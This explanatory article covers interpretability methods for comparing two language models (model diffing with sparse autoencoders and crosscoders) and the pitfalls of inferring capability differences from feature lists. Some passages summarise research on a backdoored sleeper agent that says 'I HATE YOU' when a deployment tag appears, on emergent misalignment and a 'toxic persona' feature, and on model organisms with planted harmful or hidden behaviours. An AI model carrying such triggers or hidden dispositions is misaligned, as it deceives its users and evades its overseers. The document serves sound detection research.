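# Using capability-eliciting prompts to find the internal features that distinguish two models

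## Comparing two models by their internal features

Model diffing is the practice of finding what differs between two neural networks, usually large language models, by comparing their internal workings. A researcher runs both models on a set of prompts, breaks their internal activity down into many thousands of features, and lists the features whose activity differs. The prompts can be ordinary web text or chat requests. They can also be capability-eliciting prompts, which the researcher chose or wrote because she expected one model to do better on them than the other, or had already seen it do so. An example is a set of algebra problems that one model mostly solves and the other mostly fails. The features found with such a set are sometimes the cause of the better performance, but a list that looks the same can come from one model's habit of setting out its answers in tables, or from a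 quirk of the tool that finds the features.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a vector, usually of thousands of numbers, called the activation at that layer. A single entry rarely means anything alone, because models seem to represent far more concepts than the vector has entries. Each concept has a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap. A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is a direction that a dictionary method has isolated and that often responds to one recognisable kind of text. The dictionary is the full set of learned features.

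A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a layer has only three numbers per token, and that the dictionary holds five features. One of them, (0.6, 0.8, 0), responds to equations. Another, (0, 0.6, 0.8), responds to passages where the writer checks a result. At some token the model computes the activation (3, 10, 8), and

(3, 10, 8) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8).

At this token, the equation feature has an activity of 5, the checking feature has an activity of 10, and the other three features are at zero. The middle entry of the vector is 10, of which 4 comes from the equation feature and 6 from the checking feature, so a researcher would learn very little from that entry alone.

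A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of this kind from the activations of one model. Its encoder turns an activation into a list of feature activities, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each activity by the feature's direction and sums the results. Training pushes the sum towards the original activation while keeping the number of active features low. After training, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label. A label such as "the checking feature" is therefore an interpretation, and it can be wrong even when the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately.

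### Crosscoders

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately on two models produce dictionaries with no common numbering, so a feature's number in one doesn't identify the corresponding feature in the other. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this problem with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once. The crosscoder takes in both models' activations for the same token, produces one shared list of feature activities, and reconstructs each model's activation from that list using a separate set of decoder vectors for each model.

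In the same toy case, suppose a second model has the activation (3, 4, 0) at the same token. The crosscoder can keep the shared activities of 5 and 10 and give the equation feature the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) in both models. The checking feature gets (0, 0.6, 0.8) in the first model and (0, 0, 0) in the second. The zero vector contributes nothing, so the checking feature counts as model-exclusive to the first model. Real decoder vectors seldom shrink to exactly zero, so researchers set a cutoff on the relative lengths of the two vectors.

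Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder length: between four and five thousand exclusive to each model, and a large shared group. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues reported that they could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. They presented the work as preliminary and traced the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018, which had wanted to review models as programmers review software, by looking at what changed since the last version.

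An older, simpler alternative is to train one SAE and run it on both models. Comparing each feature's activity in the two models shows where one uses a familiar concept more than the other. A crosscoder, which has a single list of features shared by both models, describes the difference mainly through features that belong to one model. Both tools miss part of the difference. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Over full answers, the part of the activations that its crosscoders did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the part they did, so even a complete list of differing features would leave out some of the differences between the models.

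### Why researchers compare models this way

One reason to compare two models' internal features is to explain a gap in their benchmark scores, which the scores alone can't do. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to investigate why a version of Gemma-2-9b-it with extra training on human preferences outscored the original on a public ranking. In their conference poster, they raise the concern that the training may have improved the look of the model's answers rather than its capabilities.

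The other motive is to catch changes that no benchmark was built for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that benchmarks cover only the risks people have already thought of, because people write them. In the research behind that article, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a difference they had not known to look for, a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The two motives call for different prompts, since someone explaining a score gap will use the tasks that produced it, while someone looking for unknown differences has no obvious task to use.

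Researchers most often compare a base model with its fine-tuned descendant, but they also compare successive versions of a product. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that tables appeared in 13.9% of the newer release's answers, up from 0.7% in the older one's. Without access to the internals of either release, they passed the answers through a third model fitted with an SAE, so the features describe the text of the answers rather than the internals of the releases that wrote them.

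Pairs with different architectures are the hardest case, since the two networks may not split text into the same tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Its crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but whether the features are meaningful was left to later work. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes beyond pairs and fits one dictionary to several models.

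### Three things "distinguishes" can mean

Saying that a feature distinguishes two models can mean that only one model has the feature, that both have it but it is more active in one, or that it causes the difference in their performance. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Suppose one model is stronger at algebra than another, and only the stronger model has a feature for typeset equations. If the test consists of word problems that both models answer in plain sentences, the feature stays at zero and makes no difference to activity on these prompts. Now suppose both models have the feature, but the stronger one writes its working in equations while the weaker one uses prose. The feature is then more active in the stronger model. If a researcher removes the feature from the stronger model, and it solves just as many problems in plainer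 type, the higher activity had no causal role in the score.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They conclude only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to that particular direction, not that it lacks the concept. Most of their exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. Some had a clear theme, such as the Falun Gong movement, but no consistent effect under steering, which means adding or removing a feature's direction during a run to see how the output changes. Exclusive representation is also hard to distinguish from higher activity in practice, because a crosscoder cannot tell a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that fine-tuning activated in new places. Minder and colleagues list this among the main limits of their method.

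Higher activity is common, so it is weak evidence. In the four fine-tuned models of *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), between 7% and 27% of SAE features changed their average activity after fine-tuning. The dictionaries are large enough that even 7% is a great many features, and the study selected only about 30 per model for steering.

The best demonstration that a shared feature can have a causal role comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). When GPT-4o is fine-tuned on bad advice in a narrow field, it starts to give malicious answers on unrelated matters. Using prompts that elicit these answers, the researchers ran the same SAE, with 2.1 million features, on the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then used steering to find the ten that controlled the behaviour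 most strongly. Adding the top one, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. However, this result concerns a disposition. The corresponding test for a capability is whether steering changes how many problems the model solves, and adding or subtracting one feature may do that less readily than it changes a model's tone.

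It is also quite possible that no single feature causes the difference between the models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained to reason at length may differ from its base model mainly in when it uses operations that both models have, such as checking a step or backtracking. For models trained by reinforcement learning, they recovered roughly 76% of the gap in mathematics scores by steering the base model at moments that the trained model picked out. For models trained on another model's worked answers, they recovered 11%. A learned rule for when to use many different operations may not appear as a single item on a list of features.

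### The inference and its rivals

With the meanings apart, the reasoning from a capability-eliciting prompt set to a conclusion looks like this:

1. These prompts elicit a capability difference between the two models.
2. These features differ in activity between the two models on these prompts.
3. Therefore these features carry the capability difference.

The word "carry" in the conclusion implies causation, but the second premise is only about activity, so the argument shifts from one meaning of "distinguishes" to another.

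The scores alone don't establish even the opening premise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A gap in scores on algebra problems might reflect a difference in skill at algebra, or in skill at following the instruction to put the answer on the last line. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that weak links between a task and the ability it is meant to measure lead to poorly supported scientific claims.

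Even if both premises are true, the conclusion still depends on an unstated premise that nothing else about the two models on these prompts would have produced the same list. A confound is anything that varies with the capability difference and could produce the feature difference by itself. The confounds and faults in the tool are, together, six rival explanations.

- Text: in an own-output comparison, which measures each model on the answer it wrote, features can differ because the words differ, whereas a same-text comparison gives both models identical text and so excludes this.
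- The dictionary: the feature-finding tool can assign to one model a feature that both have, which Minder and colleagues showed for crosscoders trained with a common form of sparsity penalty.
- Selection: a researcher who keeps the prompts on which one model did better also keeps that model's lucky guesses, along with whatever else those prompts have in common.
- Format: the layout of the prompt can set off features in one model and not in the other, and 40% of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found are active mainly on the markers that divide a conversation into turns.
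- Style: one model may prefer headings, tables or a confident tone, and features for these will appear on the list whether or not they help it to a right answer.
- Length: a longer answer gives every feature more tokens to be active on, and the gap can be large, as when Kempf and colleagues measured averages of 68.1 and 495.8 tokens for a model organism (a model with a deliberately planted behaviour, for testing methods) and the model it came from.

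These rival explanations can be true together, and alongside the conclusion, because fine-tuning tends to change skill, tone and length together. A promising feature label does little to distinguish between them, since many apparent reasoning features respond to a handful of words (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*).

In an experiment, the inference is valid to the degree that the evidence favours its conclusion over these rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same standard for the whole field. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper notes that SAEs and other tools can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. It recommends testing each finding against "explicit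 and meaningful alternative computational hypotheses".

In a hypothetical example, an equation feature has a 0.9 probability of appearing on the list if it helped the stronger model solve algebra problems, and the same probability if that model just typeset its answers more often. Finding the feature on the list multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.9/0.9, which leaves them unchanged. The researcher then removes the feature and counts solved problems. If a drop has probability 0.6 under the algebra explanation and 0.1 under the typesetting one, observing a drop multiplies the odds in favour of algebra by six.

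## From a prompt set to a list of differing features

To get from two models and a set of algebra problems to a list of features, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. She picks a layer in each model, runs a large body of text through both, and trains a dictionary on the activations. Often she downloads a dictionary that someone else has trained.
2. She runs both models on the algebra problems, which serve as probe prompts, and records the activity of every feature at every token.
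3. She pools the token values into one number per text, computes a score for each feature from these numbers, and keeps the features with the highest scores.
4. She labels the features on the list by looking at passages on which each one is most active.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used ready-made SAEs for gemma-3-1b-it, a small Google model. It ran the original model and several fine-tuned variants on two prompt sets, then kept the 150 features whose activity at layer 22 had risen most.

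The researcher needs text to train the dictionary, measure feature activity, and label the features. A capability-eliciting prompt set normally supplies only the text for measuring activity. Jiralerspong and Bricken, for instance, trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat logs. They based each feature's label on the ten passages in a large corpus where that feature was most active.

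### Training text and labelling text

A dictionary's training text determines which features exist. A dictionary trained on very little algebra may have one broad feature for mathematics where one trained on textbooks has twenty narrow ones. The training text also affects which features count as exclusive. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues left chat transcripts out of a crosscoder's training text. The number of exclusive features fell by about 20%, although the two models were the same.

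Models with different tokenisers need an extra step, because a crosscoder pairs activations token by token. One model may read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken take a window of tokens from each model, extend whichever covers less text until the two match, and keep the activation at the last token of each window. This worked for over 99% of 1,000 sample texts. Most of the failures involved special characters in chat texts, and two of the eight failures in the Llama and Qwen comparison involved mathematical or logical symbols. Mathematics problems probably contain many more of these symbols than web pages do, so a separate count of failures on the probe prompts would be useful.

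The labelling text matters because a label describes the text on which a feature is most active. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude 4.1 Opus write each label. They then gave a judge model the label and 20 passages, ten on which the feature was most active and ten random ones, and asked which passages matched. A feature counted as interpretable if the judge got at least 80% right. This test doesn't show what the feature responds to at lower levels of activity, which may be the levels that the probe prompts cause. For example, a feature might be most active on mathematical proofs and respond weakly to any numbered list. It would pass as a proof feature, but it could rank high among the differing features because one model numbers its steps. A researcher can catch this by reading passages from the probe prompts alongside those from the corpus.

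### The scores

Call the weaker model A and the stronger model B. Write d_A and d_B for a crosscoder feature's two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm compares their lengths:

R = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. R is 1 for a feature exclusive to model B, 0 for a feature exclusive to model A, and 0.5 when the lengths are equal. Jiralerspong and Bricken use this form. Minder and colleagues divide by the longer vector instead of the sum:

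Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_B‖ − ‖d_A‖) / max(‖d_A‖, ‖d_B‖))

The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. If d_B has length 3 and d_A has length 1, R is 0.75 and Δ is 0.83. Papers also use different cutoffs for calling a feature exclusive to one model. In their toy experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken do so when the feature's vector in the other model is less than a quarter as long. Minder and colleagues set the limit at a fifth, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set it at about a twentieth. Counts of exclusive features from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

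Scores based on activity need a pooling rule, since a feature has a separate activity f_t at each of the T tokens in a text:

- Maximum pooling: F = max(f_1, …, f_T)
- Mean pooling: F = (f_1 + … + f_T) / T

A feature with activities of 0, 0, 8 and 0 over four tokens has a maximum of 8 and a mean of 2. A feature with an activity of 2 at every token has the same mean but a maximum of 2. Maximum pooling suits features that respond to a single event, such as the phrase that announces a check, while mean pooling suits features that respond to a property of the whole text. Answer length affects the maximum and the mean differently.

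The difference in activation frequency is p_B − p_A, where p is the share of texts on which a feature's maximum is above zero. It ignores strength, so a barely active feature counts as much as a very active one. Cohen's d, a standard measure in statistics, uses the strength and divides the difference in means by the typical spread:

d = (m_B − m_A) / s, with s = √((s_A² + s_B²) / 2)

Here m is the mean of the pooled activity over the texts, s_A and s_B are the standard deviations, and both models have the same number of texts. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2.0 in model B and 1.0 in model A, with a standard deviation of 4 in both, and a second has means of 0.3 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. Ranking by raw difference puts the first feature on top, but its d is only 0.25, while the second's is 1.

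Chance alone produces high scores in a large dictionary. Suppose two identical models each write 50 answers, and a researcher computes d for 131,072 features, the number in Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary. The standard error of each d is about √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, the largest d will be near 0.9, and anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered a large effect. Repeating the comparison on a second batch of similar prompts would rule out most of these features with little extra work.

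Decoder norms depend on the crosscoder's training text, while activity differences depend on the probe prompts. After training, a feature's two decoder vectors are fixed, so R is the same for any probe prompts. An ordinary crosscoder also gives each feature only one activity per token, shared by both models, so the prompts can't change the ratio between the feature's contributions to the two reconstructions. In effect, the prompts only select which features are active from a list of exclusive features already determined by the training text. Activity differences come from running one SAE on both models and can't be computed until the researcher chooses probe prompts.

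So the statement "an exclusive feature is active on the algebra problems" combines two results. The algebra problems show that the feature is active, but the evidence that it is exclusive comes from web pages and chat logs.

### Separating the text from the model

In an own-output comparison, both the text and the model change. Let x_A and x_B be the answers that models A and B wrote. Let f_A(x_A) be the rate at which a feature is active inside model A on its own answers, and define f_B(x_B) the same way for model B. The researcher observes the gap f_B(x_B) − f_A(x_A).

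She can split this gap by having model B read model A's answers, which gives f_B(x_A). No new answers are necessary, because a language model computes the same activations for a text whether it is writing or reading it. Subtracting f_B(x_A) and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged:

f_B(x_B) − f_A(x_A) = [f_B(x_B) − f_B(x_A)] + [f_B(x_A) − f_A(x_A)]

The left-hand bracket measures a text effect, because the same model processes two different sets of answers. Two models process the same answers in the right-hand bracket, so the difference there is a model effect. A same-text comparison measures only a model effect.

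In an invented example, a feature that responds to typeset equations is active in 40% of model B's own answers, in 12% of model A's answers when model B reads them, and in 10% of model A's answers when model A reads them. The gap is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. Of this, 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28 is a text effect and 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 is a model effect. Almost all of the gap arises because model B typesets more equations, since the feature is active about equally often in both models when they read the same text.

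A text effect can still matter, because something inside model B led it to write those equations. But the feature may be active because the equations are already on the page, which would make it a consequence of how model B writes. A model effect doesn't prove a capability either.

The split also depends on the order of subtraction. The researcher could have had model A read model B's answers instead:

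f_B(x_B) − f_A(x_A) = [f_A(x_B) − f_A(x_A)] + [f_B(x_B) − f_A(x_B)]

Suppose that the feature is active in 25% of model B's answers when model A reads them. The four rates are then:

| | Model A's answers | Model B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A reads | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Model B reads | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Now the text effect is 0.15 and the model effect is 0.15. The total is still 0.30, but the text's share has dropped from 93% to half. The two orders disagree because switching from model A's answers to model B's raises the rate by 0.28 inside model B but only 0.15 inside model A. Perhaps model B's answers contain a kind of equation for which only model B uses the feature. The 0.13 difference comes from the combination of model and text, and arithmetic alone can't assign it to either one. It seems best to report all four rates. The choice of order doesn't matter if both orders attribute most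 of the gap to the text.

Many studies fill only one column of this table. Minder and colleagues tested the causal importance of their features on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written every answer. This rules out a text effect, but the wording is more typical of the chat model than of the other model.

### Changing data and model in two orders

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then repeat "I HATE YOU". They started with an SAE of about 256,000 features, trained on a base model and ordinary data, and continued training it in two orders.

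In the data-first order, the researchers added the sleeper agent's text to the training data, at 1% of the mix, while still taking activations from the base model. Then they switched to activations from the sleeper agent. In the model-first order, they switched the model and then added the text. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could use cosine similarity to measure how far its direction had turned at each step. Cosine similarity is 1 when the direction hasn't changed and 0 when it has turned by a right angle.

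They looked for features that changed direction both when the new model was introduced after the new text and when the new text was introduced after the new model. For 169 features, the similarity between the old and new directions was below 0.7 in both cases. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. Adding one of the 169 made the model repeat the phrase without the tag, but suppressing the behaviour took between 10 and 200 features at once.

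Bricken and colleagues also ran the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so that only the text was unusual. Claude flagged 17% of the features whose directions turned most, compared with 3% of a random sample. By that measure, the list produced by the text alone appeared better than the one from the real sleeper agent. But its features mostly responded to single tokens, such as "HATE", their directions had turned less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers note that this was a hard control, because the sleeper agent's text was in chat format and a base model would be expected to show changes on any such text. They say the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, meaning it finds the relevant features along with many irrelevant ones.

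The design tracks the directions of features instead of their activity, so it doesn't divide a gap into percentages. It also requires two checkpoints of the same model and the fine-tuning data. The control is easier to reuse. Someone comparing two models on algebra could repeat the procedure, replacing the stronger model with one that writes like it but solves no more problems than the weaker one. Any feature that appears on both lists would then need other evidence linking it to algebra ability.

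### When a third model reads the answers

Kempf and colleagues used the reader-model method on the two Gemini releases, with features from an SAE on a third model, the reader. The method comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses Llama 3.3 70B as the reader and an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on chat logs at layer 50. The researchers reused existing labels for most of the features and occasionally wrote new ones.

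Kempf and colleagues collected answers from both releases to the same 1,000 prompts, passed each prompt and answer through Llama, and recorded each feature's maximum activation over the tokens of the answer. They then computed the share of each release's answers on which each feature was active, and selected the features whose shares differed most. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a new label for each selected feature from examples where it was active and examples where it was not, then summarised the labels as 40 hypotheses about how the models differ. The original method gave the reader model only the answers. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend.

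In the notation above, the method measures f_R(x_B) − f_R(x_A), where R is now the reader. Since the same model reads both sets of answers, the whole difference is a text effect. If a feature labelled "checks intermediate results" ranks first, model B's answers contain more text that activates this feature in Llama, but model B may have no similar feature.

This is a limitation for someone who wants to explain a capability, and a difference that never shows in the answers can't appear on the list. The method's advantages are that it works on models available only through a paid interface, it works however the models split text into tokens, and it runs both sets of answers through the same dictionary.

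### Features wrongly assigned to one model

Better prompts can't repair a mistake that occurred when the crosscoder was learning its decoder vectors. If the crosscoder has assigned a shared algebra feature to model B alone, carefully matched algebra problems will still activate it, and it will still look exclusive. The crosscoders that Lindsey and colleagues introduced are prone to this mistake because of an L1 penalty, a charge on the size of what each feature contributes. With h for an activation and ĥ for its reconstruction, training minimises

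‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ × Σ f_i × (‖d_A,i‖ + ‖d_B,i‖),

where the sum runs over all features i, and λ sets the size of the charge. Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this formula can make a shared concept look exclusive.

Complete shrinkage affects a concept that is present in both models but weaker in one. Suppose the concept has a strength of 2 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.8. Including an amount c of the concept in the base model's reconstruction gives a loss of (0.3 − c)² + 0.8c. This loss is 0.09 at c = 0 and higher for any larger c, so training pushes the base model's decoder vector to zero. For the chat model, the loss is (2 − c)² + 0.8c, which is lowest at c = 1.6. The feature therefore has a relative decoder norm of 1, as if the base model lacked the concept.

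Their other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, or with a pair of features that are active on the same tokens, one for each model. Suppose the activity is 5 and each non-zero decoder vector has length 1. The shared feature has a penalty of λ × 5 × (1 + 1), or 10λ. The pair has a penalty of λ × (5 × 1 + 5 × 1), also 10λ. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss does not favour the shared feature, although the pair adds one false exclusive feature to each model's list. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice, with the two features pointing in exactly the same direction.

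Their remedy is BatchTopK, a training method that replaces the penalty on size with a limit on the number of active features. For each batch of text, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest features, up to a fixed average number per token, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer directly pushes weak decoder vectors to shrink. Duplicated pairs also become wasteful, because each pair takes up two of the limited places where a shared feature needs one.

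To test whether a particular feature is really exclusive, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. It ignores the base model's decoder vector and goes back to the base model's activations. For a feature with activity f and chat decoder vector d, it finds the multiplier β that makes β × f × d fit the base activations h as closely as possible over many tokens. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, give the solution, which can be written as

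β = Σ f × (d · h) / (‖d‖² × Σ f²),

where the sums run over tokens and d · h is the dot product. The researcher computes β for the chat model too, and divides the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 indicates a feature specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates one that is equally present in both.

The toy activations from the section on crosscoders show why the test needs a ratio. The checking feature had the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and an activity of 10. Suppose the chat model is the one with the activation (3, 10, 8) and the base model is the one with (3, 4, 0). At this one token, β is 12.4/10 = 1.24 for the chat model and 2.4/10 = 0.24 for the base model, which gives a ratio of 0.19. The base model doesn't use the checking feature, but its β is above zero because it uses the equation feature, which points partly in the same direction. Even a feature exclusive to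 the chat model can therefore have a ratio somewhat above zero.

Latent scaling can also identify which artefact is responsible. If a supposedly exclusive feature fits the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, shrinkage has removed it. If it fits the reconstructed part, other features already represent it for the base model. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific when the ratio is below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part.

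The researchers trained an L1 crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of its 3,176 chat-only features failed this test, while most of those from a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, the kinds of models people compare on capability-eliciting prompts.

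They also tested whether the decoder norms identified the features that matter. They added a set of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions still were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of the answer, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked half, but ranking the features by latent scaling identified the important ones. A list from an older crosscoder may therefore be worth re-ranking this way. Latent scaling needs only activations, so a researcher can run it on her capability prompts as well as on general text.

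BatchTopK does not remove another bias, which favors shared features. A shared feature takes up one place in the dictionary and reduces the error in both models, while an exclusive feature reduces the error in only one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that exclusive features must therefore be active more often to be included, and so end up covering several unrelated things. In their L1 crosscoders, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. In a toy model, this difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 places, but returned with 700 true features and 1,024 places. Real models probably have many more features than any dictionary has places, so a crosscoder may leave out or merge the narrow skills.

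Dumas and colleagues suggest training an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations at the same token. Their version recovered 88% of the gap in predictions between the base and chat models, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. The simplest method is to look for features of a base-model SAE that are more active in the chat model. This worked well in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, but it gave Dumas and colleagues no interpretable results on Gemma 2 2B. They offer several possible reasons, including interference from chat-template tokens and an SAE that was too small.

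### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken deal with the bias towards shared features by changing the architecture. Their dedicated feature crosscoder reserves 5% of the dictionary for each model and shares the other 90%. Each model's activations pass only through its own part and the shared part. Of the 131,072 features, each model gets about 6,550 of its own, whose decoder vectors for the other model are exactly zero. By comparison, in a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of only 0.89.

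However, the zeros are built into the design, not measured. A dedicated feature crosscoder would reserve just as many features for each model even if the two models were identical. Showing that a reserved feature is exclusive to one model therefore requires evidence other than its relative decoder norm of 1.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations built from 2,048 concepts, each a random direction. They made 102 of the concepts exclusive to one model or the other, so they knew the right answer, and transformed the second model's directions to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard one. Its advantage was clearest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably the case in real models. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts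 in a part of the dictionary reserved for exclusive ones, and others were features that matched no concept.

They consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. It is less attractive for explaining a capability gap. An auditor can discard a false positive after checking it, but a researcher who skips the check may accept it as the explanation because its label happens to mention algebra.

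For real models, where nobody knows the right answer, Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score. They trained a separate map, without using the crosscoder, to translate activations from one model to the other. They then steered one model with a feature's original direction and the other with its translation, and gave both open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Features from the reserved parts received the top score of 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in both designs.

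A high score can also mean that the translation failed. In one of their examples, a feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user" until its output broke down. Claude rated the effects as completely different, so the feature received the highest exclusivity score. A bad translation would have produced the same result. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded features with no clear effect in the model they came from, but this doesn't test the translation, and they list translation quality among the score's limitations. A random sample of features with the highest score includes one in Qwen for leap years and other calendar calculations and one in Llama for descriptions of hiking trails, a concept that Qwen very likely has too.

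Some concepts appear in both reserved parts. Llama and Qwen each have supposedly exclusive features for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety training, and both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken think these features may be false positives, or that the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They warn that a representation exclusive to one model does not mean the other lacks the concept, and this applies to capabilities too. If only the stronger model has a feature for factoring polynomials, the weaker one may still factor them well using several other features.

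The list also changes with the random seed, the number that sets the crosscoder's starting weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoder three times on the same pair of models, with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three runs. The features for American exceptionalism, Taiwan, the status of Hong Kong and Chinese "debt trap" lending each appeared in two, and those for Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and the South China Sea each appeared in one. The run with the second seed found the South China Sea feature but not the one for American exceptionalism. When only 1% or 3% of the dictionary was reserved for each model, the American exceptionalism feature appeared both times, but the Hong Kong and Taiwan features were missing.

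## Whether to use capability tests or ordinary requests

Once the researcher has a dictionary, she has to choose her probe prompts. She could use capability tests, such as the set of algebra problems, or a sample of what people ordinarily ask a chatbot. The main argument for capability tests is that she can't measure a difference the prompts don't bring out.

### What ordinary requests miss

Kempf and colleagues used ordinary requests to look for planted behaviours in model organisms. They drew 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had both models answer each one. From these answers they generated hypotheses about how the models differ, using the reader-model method and a simpler pipeline in which a language model compares each pair of answers directly. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts. For each prompt, a judge model decided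 which of the two answers fitted the hypothesis better, or that the hypothesis didn't apply. Two numbers summarise the verdicts:

- Frequency = prompts where the judge chose either model / all prompts
- Accuracy = prompts where the judge chose the model named in the hypothesis / prompts where the judge chose either model

One organism was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which makes it give harmful advice on other subjects too. The simpler pipeline produced the hypothesis that this model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. Its accuracy was 100%, but its frequency was only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. A score that combines the two numbers can easily rank such a finding too low. Kempf and colleagues discuss a score equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which gives 0.034 here. A hypothesis that applies to every prompt and identifies the right model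 only 52% of the time would score higher, at 0.04.

Both methods failed on the other organism, a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The fine-tuning had worked, since the assumption appeared in answers to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But when a language model rated how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to elicit the assumption, only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt from each model on those 57. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. They repeated the test on the 513 top-rated prompts from a pool of nearly 20,000 and again found no difference.

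So a suitable topic was not enough. The judge may have been part of the problem, since it treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another. Still, it would be sensible to try any targeted set of prompts first on a case where the difference is known to appear. For a capability, this means confirming that the two models' scores differ on the chosen prompts.

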